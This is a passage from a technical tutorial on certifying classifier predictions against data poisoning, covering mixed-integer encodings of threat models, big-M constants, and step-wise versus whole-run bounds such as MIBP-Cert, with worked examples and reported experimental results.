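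| FLIP, with limit l | Labels are wrong | Up to l labels changed | Label markers summing to at most l |
| FAKE, with limit k | Some records are false | Up to k records removed | Removal markers summing to at most k |

Each component can target a group by constraining the markers outside the group to zero. In an example from Meyer and colleagues, a table of nine job applicants, allowing any one label to be wrong gives ten datasets, including the original. Allowing only a wrongful rejection of a Black applicant gives three. Targeting can also greatly increase the share of predictions that can be certified. On the Adult Income dataset, which has 32,561 training records, they certified 72.9% of test predictions when any 0.1% of labels could be wrong, and 97.0% when only women's negative labels could be.

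Order matters when a threat model combines components. Suppose one missing woman with a positive label may be added and one woman's label may be flipped. If the addition comes first, the flip can apply to the new record and produce an added woman with a negative label, which is impossible if the flip comes first. Meyer and colleagues prove that the order MISS, FLIP, FAKE gives the largest set of possible datasets, which contains the sets from the other orders. A list of constraints has no order, so its author has to state whether an added record may have a flipped label.

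Their certifier, which runs decision-tree learning on whole sets of datasets, merges repeated components by adding their limits. A limit of one flip among men and one among women becomes a limit of two flips anywhere, which allows two among women. The result is sound but looser than the user's rule. Using a separate sum of markers for each group avoids this loss.

### When whole-number variables matter

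Whole-number variables make these programs hard to solve, so it is useful to know when allowing fractions would give the same result. It does for the score of a fixed linear model. As the five-category example in the previous section showed, non-negative one-hot entries that sum to 1 give the same range of scores as the valid answers.

During training, even for a linear model, the relaxation can include steps that neither real answer produces. Suppose a yes-or-no answer is coded as (t, 1 − t), the weights are (1, −1), the target is 0 and the loss is squared error. The score is 2t − 1, and the gradient for the first weight is 2(2t − 1)t. This gradient is 0 for "no" (t = 0) and 2 for "yes" (t = 1), so a training step either leaves the weight unchanged or lowers it. At the fraction t = 0.25 the gradient is −0.25, so the relaxation also includes a step that raises the weight.

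The same distinction applies to the markers. In the four-record example of the previous section, training takes one step from zero weights, and the test score works out as

0.275 − 0.175s₁ − 0.175s₂ − 0.1s₃ − 0.1s₄.

If the markers may be fractions between 0 and 1 that sum to at most 1, the lowest score is still 0.1. A linear program with no whole-number variables therefore certifies the prediction that the interval budget rule narrowly failed to certify. The interval rule lacked a single set of markers shared by both weights. In a case this simple, it is enough to rank the labels by how much flipping each one lowers the score, then flip the n labels that lower it most. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses such a ranking and extends it to problems with several classes.

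Fractional markers do lose precision after a nonlinear step. Sosnin and colleagues point out that relaxed markers allow more than n records to be partly altered, for the same total alteration. Suppose two records each contribute ReLU(1 − dᵢ) to a sum, where dᵢ is a change of at most 2sᵢ and sᵢ is the record's marker, and only one record may change. Altering one record fully brings its contribution to 0 and leaves the other at 1, so the true minimum is 1. Relaxed markers also allow s₁ = s₂ = 0.5, in which case both changes can be 1 and both contributions fall to 0, so the relaxed minimum is 0.

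The relaxed program still gives a sound bound, so it makes sense to solve it first and restore the integer constraints only for the predictions it fails to certify.

### Choosing big-M

The constant M in a switched constraint must be large enough to exclude nothing when the switch is off. Making M larger than necessary permits the same datasets but weakens the relaxation. Suppose one of 1,000 measurements may be too low by up to 3. The constraint 0 ≤ x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ 3sᵢ uses the smallest valid constant, so the changes total at most 3 even when the markers sᵢ are fractional. If the constraints are instead 0 ≤ x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ 3 and x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ 1000sᵢ, a marker of 0.003 allows the full change of 3, and a budget of one record allows 333 such changes. The solver then has to rule out these fractional solutions by branching.

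Very large constants also magnify the effect of the solver's rounding tolerance. According to *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, Gurobi's solver by default accepts a value within 0.00001 of a whole number as whole. With M = 1,000,000, a switch that counts as "off" can therefore still allow a change of 9.999, compared with about 0.01 when M = 1,000. This slack admits datasets that the rules forbid, so the solver can return a false counterexample, which retraining would expose.

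An M that is too small is worse, because it removes permitted datasets and makes the certificate false. If the age domain runs to 100 but the program uses 80, the certificate doesn't cover replacing a record with that of a 95-year-old. This mistake is harder to spot inside the network. If the input to a ReLU can reach 12 on some permitted dataset and its constraint uses M = 10, no solution of the program represents training on that dataset. The solver gives no warning, because it finds the optimum over the remaining datasets. *OptArgus* (2026), a paper on detecting errors in optimisation models written by language models, illustrates both mistakes with a scheduling plan about 100 time units long. Setting M = 1,000,000 makes the relaxation nearly useless, and M = 10 may forbid legitimate schedules.

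Guessing M is common in other uses of optimisation. *Robust subset selection* (2020) sets M to a multiple of the largest coefficient in a heuristic solution, and notes that this may exclude the true optimum. Pineda and Morales (2018), in *Solving Linear Bilevel Problems Using Big-Ms*, give a counterexample showing that tuning M by trial and error can fail. A user who wants a good solution may accept that risk, but a proof can't rely on a guessed M.

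For changes to the data, the rule usually supplies the constant, such as ε in the first formula of this section. For quantities inside the network, Sosnin and colleagues take M from any sound bounding method, such as interval arithmetic, and tighten it by solving smaller optimisation problems. A useful test is to train on a few permitted datasets and insert every weight, activation and gradient into the program. If a constraint fails, either M is too small or the formula is wrong. Passing the test doesn't prove that M is large enough for every permitted dataset.

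Solvers also offer ways to avoid M. An indicator constraint encodes the if-then rule directly, and a special ordered set (SOS) constraint limits how many variables in a list may be nonzero. According to Gurobi's guide, these may give more accurate solutions but often take more computing time.

### A threat model for ten records

Two clinics recorded patients' self-rated health, a measurement and an outcome:

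| Record | Clinic | Health | Measurement | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | good | 2.0 | +1 |
| 2 | North | fair | 3.5 | −1 |
| 3 | North | good | 1.5 | +1 |
| 4 | North | missing | 2.5 | −1 |
| 5 | North | poor | 4.0 | −1 |
| 6 | North | good | 2.0 | +1 |
| 7 | South | fair | 3.0 | −1 |
| 8 | South | good | 1.0 | +1 |
| 9 | South | poor | 4.5 | −1 |
| 10 | South | fair | 2.5 | +1 |

At most two labels are wrong, and at most one of those is from the South clinic. A measurement may be off by up to 0.5, but only if the label in the same record is wrong. The missing answer could be any of the three. At most one other patient overstated their health, by one grade. Everything else is correct.

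Let sᵢ mark a wrong label and tᵢ an overstated answer, and let pᵢ, fᵢ and gᵢ be the one-hot entries for poor, fair and good. All of these are 0 or 1. The full threat model is:

- s₁ + … + s₁₀ ≤ 2
- s₇ + s₈ + s₉ + s₁₀ ≤ 1
- y′ᵢ = (1 − 2sᵢ)yᵢ for every i
- xᵢ − 0.5sᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + 0.5sᵢ for every i
- p₄ + f₄ + g₄ = 1
- gᵢ = 1 − tᵢ, fᵢ = tᵢ, pᵢ = 0 for records 1, 3, 6 and 8
- fᵢ = 1 − tᵢ, pᵢ = tᵢ, gᵢ = 0 for records 2, 7 and 10
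- pᵢ = 1, fᵢ = gᵢ = 0 for records 5 and 9
- t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₆ + t₇ + t₈ + t₁₀ ≤ 1

One can check the list of constraints using datasets that the written rules clearly allow or forbid, by setting the unknowns to each dataset's values and checking whether the constraints hold.

| Change to the table (record 4 is "fair" unless stated) | Should be | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No other change | Allowed | All markers are 0 |
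| Labels 1 and 7 wrong, measurement 7 is 3.4 | Allowed | One wrong label per clinic |
| Label 1 wrong, measurement 1 is exactly 2.5 | Allowed | The largest permitted error |
| Record 8 is "fair" and record 4 is "poor" | Allowed | The missing answer does not use the budget |
| Labels 7 and 8 wrong | Forbidden | Two wrong labels in South |
| Labels 1, 2 and 3 wrong | Forbidden | Three wrong labels |
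| Measurement 2 is 3.6, all labels right | Forbidden | s₂ = 0 fixes the measurement |
| Record 8 is "poor" | Forbidden | Two grades lower |
| Records 1 and 8 are both "fair" | Forbidden | Two overstated answers |
| Record 4 is both "poor" and "good" | Forbidden | The entries sum to 2 |

Counting the permitted combinations gives a further check on the constraints. There are 56 ways to choose at most two wrong labels out of ten, and excluding the 6 that put both in South leaves 50. Multiplying by 3 missing answers and 8 choices for the overstated one (nobody or one of seven patients) gives 1,200 combinations. A short program can try all 2²⁰ settings of the twenty free 0/1 variables, and exactly 1,200 should satisfy the constraints. If more do, the threat model is looser than intended, and safe predictions may fail to be certified. If fewer do, some permitted dataset is missing, and no certificate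 can be trusted until the constraints are corrected.

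## Bounding the trained model one training step at a time

Constraints on the data describe which datasets are possible. Certifying a prediction also requires working out which models training can produce from those datasets. MIBP-Cert, where MIBP stands for mixed-integer bilinear program, does this by solving separate optimisation problems for each training step (Lorenz et al., NeurIPS 2025). It finds the lowest and highest value each parameter can have after the step, and the next step starts from the box formed by these ranges. *BiCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) describes an earlier version of the method.

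### The program for one step

For one layer of the network, let z be the input, W the weights and b the biases. The layer computes weighted sums u, and the ReLU turns these into v, the input of the next layer. The last layer gives the score s. Write y′ for the possible true label, +1 or −1. The constraints for one training step are:

| Part of the step | Constraint | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
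| Data | The rules of the threat model | Any 0/1 variables in the rules |
| Parameters before the step | lower limit ≤ θ ≤ upper limit | Nothing |
| Layer | u = Wz + b | Products of unknowns |
| ReLU | v = max(0, u) | One 0/1 variable per ReLU |
| Slope of the hinge loss | −y′ if y′s ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | One 0/1 variable |
| Gradient for a weight | gradient for u × z | Products of unknowns |
| Gradient for the layer's input | sum of weight × gradient for u | Products of unknowns |
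| Update | θ′ = θ − α × average gradient | Nothing |

The data, layer, loss and gradient rows repeat for every record in the batch. All the records share one set of parameters.

The ReLU is where the program becomes mixed-integer. Suppose u can lie anywhere between −2 and 2. Sosnin and colleagues encode the ReLU with a 0/1 variable a and four inequalities:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ u, v ≤ 2a, v ≤ u + 2(1 − a).

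If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force v = u, and the first then requires u ≥ 0. If a = 0, the first and third force v = 0, and the second then requires u ≤ 0. The backward pass can reuse a, because the gradient passes through a ReLU unchanged when a = 1 and becomes zero when a = 0. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign needs no 0/1 variable, since its state is already known.

The program is bilinear because it contains products of unknowns. The weights are unknown from the second step onwards, because the first step's data were uncertain. Such products appear even in the first step, because the gradient for a weight multiplies the layer's input by a slope that may depend on the same uncertain record.

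Solvers deal with a product by putting a relaxation in its place and splitting the range of one factor when the relaxation is too loose. If w and z both lie between 0 and 1, for example, a solver can replace p = wz with

p ≥ 0, p ≥ w + z − 1, p ≤ w, p ≤ z.

At w = z = 0.5 the true product is 0.25, but these inequalities allow anything from 0 to 0.5. In general, the error is at most a quarter of the product of the widths of the intervals for w and z. Wider parameter boxes therefore give looser relaxations, and the solver needs more splits to reach the same precision.

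For a network with m parameters, MIBP-Cert minimises and maximises the updated value of each parameter, which takes 2m optimisations per step. Only the objective changes between these optimisations, so Gurobi can keep the constraints in memory and start each search from an earlier solution. Each limit should come from the solver's dual bound, which is valid even if the solver runs out of time, and not from the incumbent, the best solution found so far.

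After step i, the limits satisfy

lowerᵢ ≤ Aᵢ(D′, θ) ≤ upperᵢ for every D′ in T(D) and every θ in the box from step i − 1,

where Aᵢ is the i-th training step. The initial parameters are known, so the first box is a single point. If one box contains every parameter value that training could have reached, the next box does too, and so the last box is a valid set of parameter bounds.

To certify a prediction, MIBP-Cert needs only a forward pass, with the test input fixed and the parameters allowed to take any value in the last box. For each other class, the solver minimises the candidate class's score minus that class's score. If every minimum is positive, MIBP-Cert certifies the prediction. Otherwise it abstains.

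Lorenz and colleagues extend the program to convolutional layers, which are weighted sums with shared weights, and to smooth activation functions, which they enclose between straight lines. For example, for inputs between 0 and 1, the sigmoid function lies between 0.25x + 0.48 and 0.25x + 0.5. These limits keep the certificate sound but make the step inexact. Using more line segments tightens the limits but adds more 0/1 variables.

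### A network with two inputs

Lorenz and colleagues illustrate the method with a network small enough to solve by hand. It has two inputs, two ReLUs and six weights, which start at values that give

u₁ = x₁ + x₂, u₂ = x₁ − x₂, s = −ReLU(u₁) + ReLU(u₂).

The training record has inputs (1, 1) and label +1, and each input may be off by up to 1, so both lie in [0, 2].

Interval arithmetic gives u₁ the range [0, 4] and u₂ the range [−2, 2]. After the ReLUs the ranges are [0, 4] and [0, 2], so the score lies in −[0, 4] + [0, 2] = [−4, 2]. No input can score 2, because that would need both u₁ = 0, which requires both inputs to be 0, and u₂ = 2, which requires x₁ = 2.

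The exact program uses the same x₁ and x₂ in both sums. If x₁ is at least x₂, the score simplifies to −2x₂. Otherwise the second ReLU outputs 0 and the score is −(x₁ + x₂). Neither expression can be positive, and the inputs (2, 2) give −4, so the exact range is [−4, 0].

Now suppose that at most one of the two inputs is wrong. With 0/1 markers c₁ and c₂, the extra constraints are

−c₁ ≤ x₁ − 1 ≤ c₁, −c₂ ≤ x₂ − 1 ≤ c₂, c₁ + c₂ ≤ 1.

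| Input that may change | Range of x₁ + x₂ | Range of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Only x₁ | [1, 3] | [−2, −1] |
| Only x₂ | [1, 3] | [−3, 0] |
| Either, but not both | [1, 3] | [−3, 0] |

A single interval run can't use this rule and still returns [−4, 2]. Two interval runs, one for each input that may change, also give [−3, 0] in this small case.

The training step shows what the rule does to a parameter. Let w₅ be the weight on the first ReLU, which starts at −1. The score is never positive, so the hinge loss always has slope −1, and the gradient for w₅ is −(x₁ + x₂). With learning rate 0.1, the new weight is

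w₅′ = −1 + 0.1(x₁ + x₂).

If both inputs may change, x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 4] and the new weight lies in [−1, −0.6]. If only one may change, the sum lies in [1, 3] and the weight lies in [−0.9, −0.7], an interval half as wide.

Without the rule, interval arithmetic also gives [−1, −0.6] for w₅, and it matches the exact limits for the other five weights. Its score range is too wide, but this doesn't widen the parameter box in this step. The narrower box comes entirely from the rule about the data. Exact arithmetic makes more difference in later steps, when the parameters are uncertain too.

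### Why exact steps let the bounds shrink

Interval subtraction, as noted earlier, widens the parameter box at every update. Lorenz and colleagues give the rule for FullCert:

new width = old width + α × width of the gradient.

The rule treats the parameter and its gradient as unrelated, but the gradient depends on the parameter, and near a minimum, subtracting it usually lowers high values and raises low ones. MIBP-Cert includes the update in the program, so the same unknown θ appears in the forward pass, in the gradient and in the subtraction.

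A model with one parameter shows the difference. Let the loss be (θ − x)², where x is a measurement that may be off by 0.1 either way. The gradient is 2(θ − x), so with learning rate 0.1 the update is

θ′ = θ − 0.2(θ − x) = 0.8θ + 0.2x.

If θ has an interval of width w, the exact width after the step is 0.8w + 0.04, because x has an interval of width 0.2. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of θ in θ − 0.2(θ − x) as independent, so it gives a width of w + 0.2w + 0.04 = 1.2w + 0.04.

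| Steps | Exact width | Interval width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 7.47 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 1,820 |

The exact width settles at 0.2, the width of the measurement. This is correct because training moves θ to x whatever x is. Exact steps shrink any interval that starts wider than 0.2. From a width of 1, an exact step gives 0.84, while an interval step gives 1.24.

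Based on their analysis of FullCert, Lorenz and colleagues recommend few training steps and a small learning rate. The example supports the first recommendation more clearly than the second. Ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1 give an interval width of 1.04, while a hundred steps at 0.01 give a width of 1.25 and make slightly less progress towards the minimum. A smaller learning rate makes the interval widen less at each step, but doesn't help if training then needs proportionally more steps.

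### Why the box can still grow

An exact step computes exact bounds for each parameter separately. Combining these bounds into a box discards any link between parameters, which can lose a certificate after a single step. In the first section's two-weight model with a doubtful label, the reachable weights were (0.4, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.1). MIBP-Cert minimises and maximises each weight exactly and gets [0.2, 0.4] and [0.1, 0.3]. Interval arithmetic produced the same box, so MIBP-Cert also fails to certify the prediction.

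Over many steps, the loss of these links can also make the bounds diverge. Lorenz and colleagues argue that their method avoids the divergence that affects interval methods. The argument uses the squared distance between the current parameter θ and the optimum θ*. With g for the gradient, one step changes this distance by

−2α(θ − θ*)g + α²g².

The second term stays under control if the learning rate falls during training and the gradients are bounded. In the convex problems that the argument covers, the gradient points away from the optimum, so (θ − θ*)g is positive and the first term reduces the distance. With interval arithmetic, this reasoning fails once the parameter box overlaps the optimum. Both factors can then have either sign, so the calculated product can be negative even though it isn't negative for any actual parameter. An exact step avoids this error, and Lorenz and colleagues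 conclude that the first term is always negative for their method and that the limitation of intervals doesn't apply to it.

This reasoning holds for every point in the box, but not for the new box that MIBP-Cert draws around the points after they move. The new box has corners that no point reached, and these can be farther from the optimum than any point was before moving.

A loss with three parameters is enough to show this:

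½(θ₁² + θ₂² + θ₃²) + 0.9(θ₁θ₂ + θ₁θ₃ + θ₂θ₃).

Its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 everywhere else. The eigenvalues are 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1, all positive, so the loss is convex and has a single minimum at zero. Linear regression on three standardised features has this Hessian when every pair of features has a correlation of 0.9.

The first parameter's update is

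θ₁′ = (1 − α)θ₁ − 0.9αθ₂ − 0.9αθ₃.

If all three parameters have intervals of width w and α is at most 1, the exact width of θ₁′ is

(1 − α)w + 0.9αw + 0.9αw = (1 + 0.8α)w.

The other two parameters behave the same way, so each exact step followed by a new box multiplies the widths by 1 + 0.8α, however small the learning rate is.

With α = 0.1 and a box in which each parameter lies between −1 and 1, one training step moves the corner (1, −1, −1) to (1.08, −0.9, −0.9). Its distance from the minimum falls from 1.73 to 1.67, as expected from the stability argument. But its first coordinate grows to 1.08, so by symmetry the new box must extend from −1.08 to 1.08 in every parameter, and its corners are 1.87 from the minimum.

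After 100 of these exact steps, the box is about 2,200 times as wide as at the start, even though gradient descent from any point in the original box would have moved closer to the minimum at every step. Interval arithmetic multiplies the widths by 1.28 per step, so its box would be about 50 billion times as wide after 100 steps.

With the same Hessian entries but only two parameters, the factor would be 1 − 0.1α and the box would shrink. The box grows more easily with more parameters. In linear regression on k standardised features with the same positive correlation between every pair, the factor is above 1 whenever that correlation exceeds 1/(k − 1), which is about 0.035 for 30 features.

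Lorenz and colleagues report that they never saw the bounds diverge in their experiments. Those runs were short, typically five to ten passes over the data, and on the two-dimensional data each pass was a single step. If the widths grew by a factor of 1.08 at each step, ten steps would only have doubled them, so the experiments could not have revealed slow growth of this kind.

One remedy is to keep some of the links between parameters. Sosnin and colleagues extend *Abstract Gradient Training* from boxes to polyhedra, sets described by linear inequalities that may involve several parameters. In the three-parameter example, the sum θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2.8α per step, and each difference between two parameters shrinks by a factor of 1 − 0.1α. If a certifier bounded the sum and two of the differences, its bounds would shrink at every step. Each additional combination of parameters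 requires another minimisation and maximisation, and a real network has far too many combinations to try them all.

### The data may change between steps

The condition on the parameter limits holds for every dataset in T(D) combined with every θ in the previous box, even if that dataset did not produce that θ. The doubtful data can therefore differ from one step's program to the next.

Suppose a model with one weight θ learns from a single record with target 1, whose feature x is missing but must be 1 or 2. The loss is ½(θx − 1)², the learning rate is 0.25 and θ starts at 0. The update is θ′ = 0.75θ + 0.25 if x = 1, and θ′ = 0.5 regardless of θ if x = 2.

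| Value in step 1 | Value in step 2 | Weight after step 1 | Weight after step 2 | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | No |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 | No |

The true weights after two steps lie between 0.4375 and 0.5. Step-by-step bounds run from 0.4375 to 0.625, three times as wide, because they allow the missing answer to differ from one step to the next. The answer satisfies its rule within each step, but it can be 2 in the first step and 1 in the second, which gives the highest weight.

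The same happens to a budget, because even if at most one label is wrong in the whole dataset, each step's program may flip one label in its own batch. The interval method of Sosnin and colleagues also renews the budget for each batch. Both methods have another weakness, which is that the worst-case records may differ between parameters. MIBP-Cert optimises each parameter separately, so even within one step, the limits for two weights may come from flipping different labels. Each limit respects the budget, but the box combines them as if both labels could be flipped at once.

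Solving a separate program for each batch also loses the rules that connect records in different batches. In the previous section's example, one of three annotators may have been careless. The solution for one batch can have the first annotator as the careless one, while the solution for the next has the second. The certificates remain sound because the bounds still cover every consistent dataset.

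When the budget is small and the batches contain the same records on every pass, a user can enforce the total budget by running a separate certification for each way of dividing the errors among the batches. With 14 batches, one wrong label requires 14 runs and two require 105. A prediction is certified if it holds in every run. However, the program still allows a different record from the same batch to be mislabeled on a second pass through the data. Ruling that out requires including several training steps in the same program, which the next section covers.

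Renewing the budget at every step is probably one reason, along with the small datasets, why MIBP-Cert and other incomplete methods gave only trivial guarantees in Sosnin and colleagues' experiments. In one experiment, a linear classifier trains on 80 flower records in batches of 20 for four passes, and up to eight of the records may be replaced. A step-by-step certifier has to allow for eight replacements in the 20-record batch at each of the 16 steps.

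### Results on continuous data

Lorenz and colleagues compare MIBP-Cert with interval methods on Two Moons, a synthetic dataset whose two classes form interleaving half circles in the plane. They use 100 training points and 200 test points, and every coordinate of every training point may be off by up to ε. Intervals describe these perturbations exactly, so any improvement comes from tighter bounds on the training computation, not from a better description of the data.

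The network has one hidden layer of 20 ReLUs and 102 parameters in total, so each step takes 204 optimisations. The batch contains all 100 training points, so one epoch, or pass over the data, is one step. With 20 ReLUs for each of 100 points, a program can need up to 2,000 binary variables for the ReLUs alone.

The table gives certified accuracy for FullCert, for the bounds of Sosnin and colleagues, and for MIBP-Cert. Sosnin and colleagues combine intervals with CROWN, which bounds each quantity by linear functions of the inputs instead of constants.

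| Radius ε | FullCert | Intervals with CROWN | MIBP-Cert | MIBP-Cert, seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.9% | 83.8% | 83.3% | 19 |
| 0.001 | 82.2% | 82.3% | 82.0% | 54 |
| 0.01 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 81.4% | 156 |

The times are averages over the first five epochs. FullCert takes about 0.01 seconds per epoch, and intervals with CROWN take 0.03 to 0.04. MIBP-Cert is more than a thousand times slower than FullCert at the smallest radius and about ten thousand times slower at the largest.

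At the two smaller radii, the extra computation brings no benefit, and MIBP-Cert certifies slightly fewer points. Its box always lies inside the interval box, so this could not happen if all the methods analysed the same training run. The differences must come from the training runs. Lorenz and colleagues took FullCert's figures from the earlier paper and trained new models for the method of Sosnin and colleagues.

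At a radius of 0.01, a tenth of the standard deviation of the random noise in the data, MIBP-Cert gains about ten percentage points over FullCert and twelve over intervals with CROWN. It loses only about two points between the smallest radius and the largest, so its bounds at the largest radius are still narrow enough to certify almost every prediction that it certified at the smallest.

The size of the gain depends on how well the competing method is set up. *BiCert* reported 44.9% for the method of Sosnin and colleagues at this radius, and the later comparison reported 69.0%. FullCert's experiments also let the test input change, which makes certification harder, while the MIBP-Cert algorithm keeps it fixed.

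Lorenz and colleagues also present MIBP-Cert as more stable than FullCert, because the reported standard deviation of its certified accuracy across random seeds is 0.06 at the largest radius, compared with 11.2 for FullCert. These numbers are probably in different units. With 200 test points, certified accuracy changes in steps of half a percentage point, so the standard deviation across ten or fewer runs must be at least 0.15 percentage points, well above 0.06, unless all the runs are identical. If 0.06 is a fraction, it equals six percentage points, and MIBP-Cert would vary about half as much as FullCert at the largest radius but somewhat more at the smallest.

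### How the computing time grows

The averages above hide a steep rise during training. Lorenz and colleagues give the time for each of the first ten epochs, in seconds:

| Epoch | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 38 | 65 | 112 |
| 5 | 14 | 65 | 321 |
| 8 | 23 | 103 | 2,626 |
| 10 | 29 | 299 | 12,502 |
| All ten | 216 | 994 | 24,363 |

The first epoch is fast at every radius because the weights are still known. From the second epoch onwards, the weights are unknowns, and as their ranges widen, the relaxations of the products become looser and more ReLUs can be either on or off. At the largest radius, the tenth epoch takes about three and a half hours, and all ten epochs take almost seven hours. At the smallest radius, all ten take less than four minutes.

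Larger networks also take longer. For one epoch at a radius of 0.01, Lorenz and colleagues report these times:

| Network | Parameters | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer of 5 ReLUs | 27 | 0.75 |
| 1 hidden layer of 10 | 52 | 1.24 |
| 1 hidden layer of 20 | 102 | 4.79 |
| 1 hidden layer of 30 | 152 | 27.7 |
| 2 hidden layers of 5 | 57 | 2.37 |
| 3 hidden layers of 5 | 87 | 6.24 |
| 4 hidden layers of 5 | 117 | 12.9 |
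| 5 hidden layers of 5 | 147 | 22.1 |

They conclude that the time corresponds roughly to the number of parameters. Wide and deep networks with similar numbers of parameters do take broadly similar times, but the time grows much faster than the number of parameters. Going from 52 to 152 parameters triples the size of the network and multiplies the time by 22. These times are also for the first epoch, when the weights are known and the programs are easiest.

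The other continuous datasets in their experiments are larger in at least one respect. Iris has four measurements of each flower and, when all three species are included, 100 training records. Breast Cancer Wisconsin has 30 features and 369 training records. A network with 20 hidden ReLUs and one output per class has 163 parameters on Iris and 662 on Breast Cancer, so one training step takes 326 and 1,324 optimisations respectively.

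Interval arithmetic and MIBP-Cert both take in a box and return a box, so a certifier can use one for some steps and the other for the rest, and the result is still sound. Lorenz and colleagues suggest such hybrids as future work. It is hard to choose which steps should use the exact program, because it solves fastest in the first steps, when interval bounds are still tight, and slowest in the later ones, when they are loosest. One compromise is to set a time limit on each optimisation. The solver then returns the dual bound it has reached, and the certifier can keep the tighter of that bound and the interval bound.

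## Putting the whole training run into one optimisation problem

Solving a separate program for each training step loses information between steps. The box passed from one program to the next contains parameter values that no dataset produces, and each program may change the data differently. Both losses disappear if a single program contains every step. Sosnin and colleagues write training as a single program in the optimisation-based form of *Abstract Gradient Training*, which bounds the final parameters. Their *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* adds the test predictions to the same program.

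### One dataset shared by every step

For a run of T steps, the program has one copy of the unknown dataset and T + 1 copies of the parameters, θ₀ to θ_T. The constraints within a step are those of the previous section. The difference is that only θ₀ is fixed in advance, and each later copy comes directly from the one before it:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α × (average gradient of batch t at θₜ₋₁).

Every batch that includes record i uses the same x′ᵢ, y′ᵢ and marker sᵢ. In the previous section's example of a missing answer, using a single unknown for the answer gives the exact limits on the weight, 0.4375 and 0.5, instead of 0.4375 and 0.625.

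A budget also covers the whole run. Suppose three records all have the feature 1 and the label +1, and at most one label is wrong. A model with one weight starts at zero and trains on one record per step for two passes, with the hinge loss and learning rate 0.1. The weight stays between −1 and 1, so each step adds 0.1 if the record's true label is +1 and subtracts 0.1 if it is −1. After six steps the weight is

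0.2(y′₁ + y′₂ + y′₃) = 0.6 − 0.4(s₁ + s₂ + s₃).

The markers sum to at most 1, so the weight is at least 0.2, and the model predicts +1 for the test input 1 whichever label is wrong. A step-by-step certifier allows for a flipped label in each of the six steps, so its limits on the weight are −0.6 and 0.6, and it cannot certify the prediction.

A whole-run program also preserves the links between parameters. It does not enclose the parameters in a box between steps, so the growth in the earlier example of three correlated parameters cannot occur.

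The program grows with the number of training steps. For the previous section's network with 20 hidden ReLUs and a batch of 100 records, encoding ten steps in one program takes up to 20,000 binary variables for the ReLUs, plus 1,000 for the hinge loss. The number of markers for altered records stays the same, because the dataset appears only once.

### Linear, quadratic and mixed-integer versions

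The 0/1 variables and the products of unknowns are what make the program hard to solve. Sosnin and colleagues compare four versions, which keep or relax each of the two:

| Version | 0/1 variables | Products of unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | May be fractions | Replaced by linear limits |
| Quadratic | May be fractions | Exact |
| Mixed-integer linear | Exact | Replaced by linear limits |
| Mixed-integer quadratic | Exact | Exact |

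Only the last version describes training exactly. The other three allow everything it allows and more, so their bounds are sound but may be wider. Fractional variables let the solver spread a budget thinly over many records and treat a ReLU or a hinge loss as partly active.

The linear limits on a product are its McCormick envelope, the general form of the four inequalities that the previous section gave for factors between 0 and 1. If a lies between a_L and a_U, and b lies between b_L and b_U, then a − a_L and b − b_L are both non-negative, and so is their product. Multiplying it out gives a lower limit on c = ab that contains no product of unknowns:

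c ≥ a_L b + a b_L − a_L b_L.

The other three pairs of distances give the rest:

- c ≥ a_U b + a b_U − a_U b_U
- c ≤ a_L b + a b_U − a_L b_U
- c ≤ a_U b + a b_L − a_U b_L

The envelope allows only the true product when either factor is at an end of its range. It is therefore exact for multiplication by a 0/1 variable, as long as that variable can't take values in between.

Envelopes remove the products but add variables. In the exact version, a neuron's weighted sum can be a single constraint, whereas the linear version needs a new variable for each product of a weight and an input. For a layer with 20 inputs and 20 outputs and a batch of 100 records, that means 40,000 new variables per step. The envelopes also depend on the ranges of the factors, which Sosnin and colleagues take from interval arithmetic. Those ranges are wide late in training, so the envelopes are loose even in a program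 that covers the whole run.

### The half-moons experiment

To measure how much each of these choices matters, Sosnin and colleagues trained the ten-parameter classifier mentioned earlier on 128 points from the half-moons dataset. The classifier is a support vector machine, a linear model trained with the hinge loss. It takes nine features (all the powers and products of the two coordinates up to degree three) and adds a constant term. Training takes seven passes over the data in batches of 64, for a total of 14 steps, and at most one of the 128 labels may be wrong.

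For each version they minimised and maximised every final parameter, with a limit of 3,600 seconds per optimisation. They also split the run into shorter windows, each starting from the box that the previous one produced. The horizon is the number of steps in each window. The table gives the total width of the ten parameter intervals, with the computing time in seconds in brackets. Interval arithmetic gave a total width of 339.7 in 2.2 seconds.

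| Horizon | Windows | Linear | Quadratic | Mixed-integer linear | Mixed-integer quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 311.3 (66) | 296.4 (4,418) | 207.5 (355) | 198.5 (290) |
| 3 | 5 | 275.4 (60) | 244.8 (28,954) | 78.2 (37,849) | 79.0 (54,192) |
| 5 | 3 | 243.7 (86) | 233.5 (30,689) | 55.8 (58,724) | 52.2 (54,634) |
| 7 | 2 | 228.5 (105) | 220.7 (25,170) | 65.5 (66,705) | 65.1 (67,847) |
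| 14 | 1 | 207.7 (157) | 201.9 (33,157) | 16.6 (9,020) | 15.3 (3,240) |

Solving each step exactly reduces the width from 339.7 to 198.5. Putting all 14 steps in one exact program reduces it to 15.3, a further factor of 13. Much of that further gain probably comes from applying the budget to the whole run instead of to each step separately. Each record appears in one of the two batches in every pass, so a single wrong label can directly affect only seven of the 14 steps. The one-step programs allow a wrong label in all 14, and it can belong to a different record each time.

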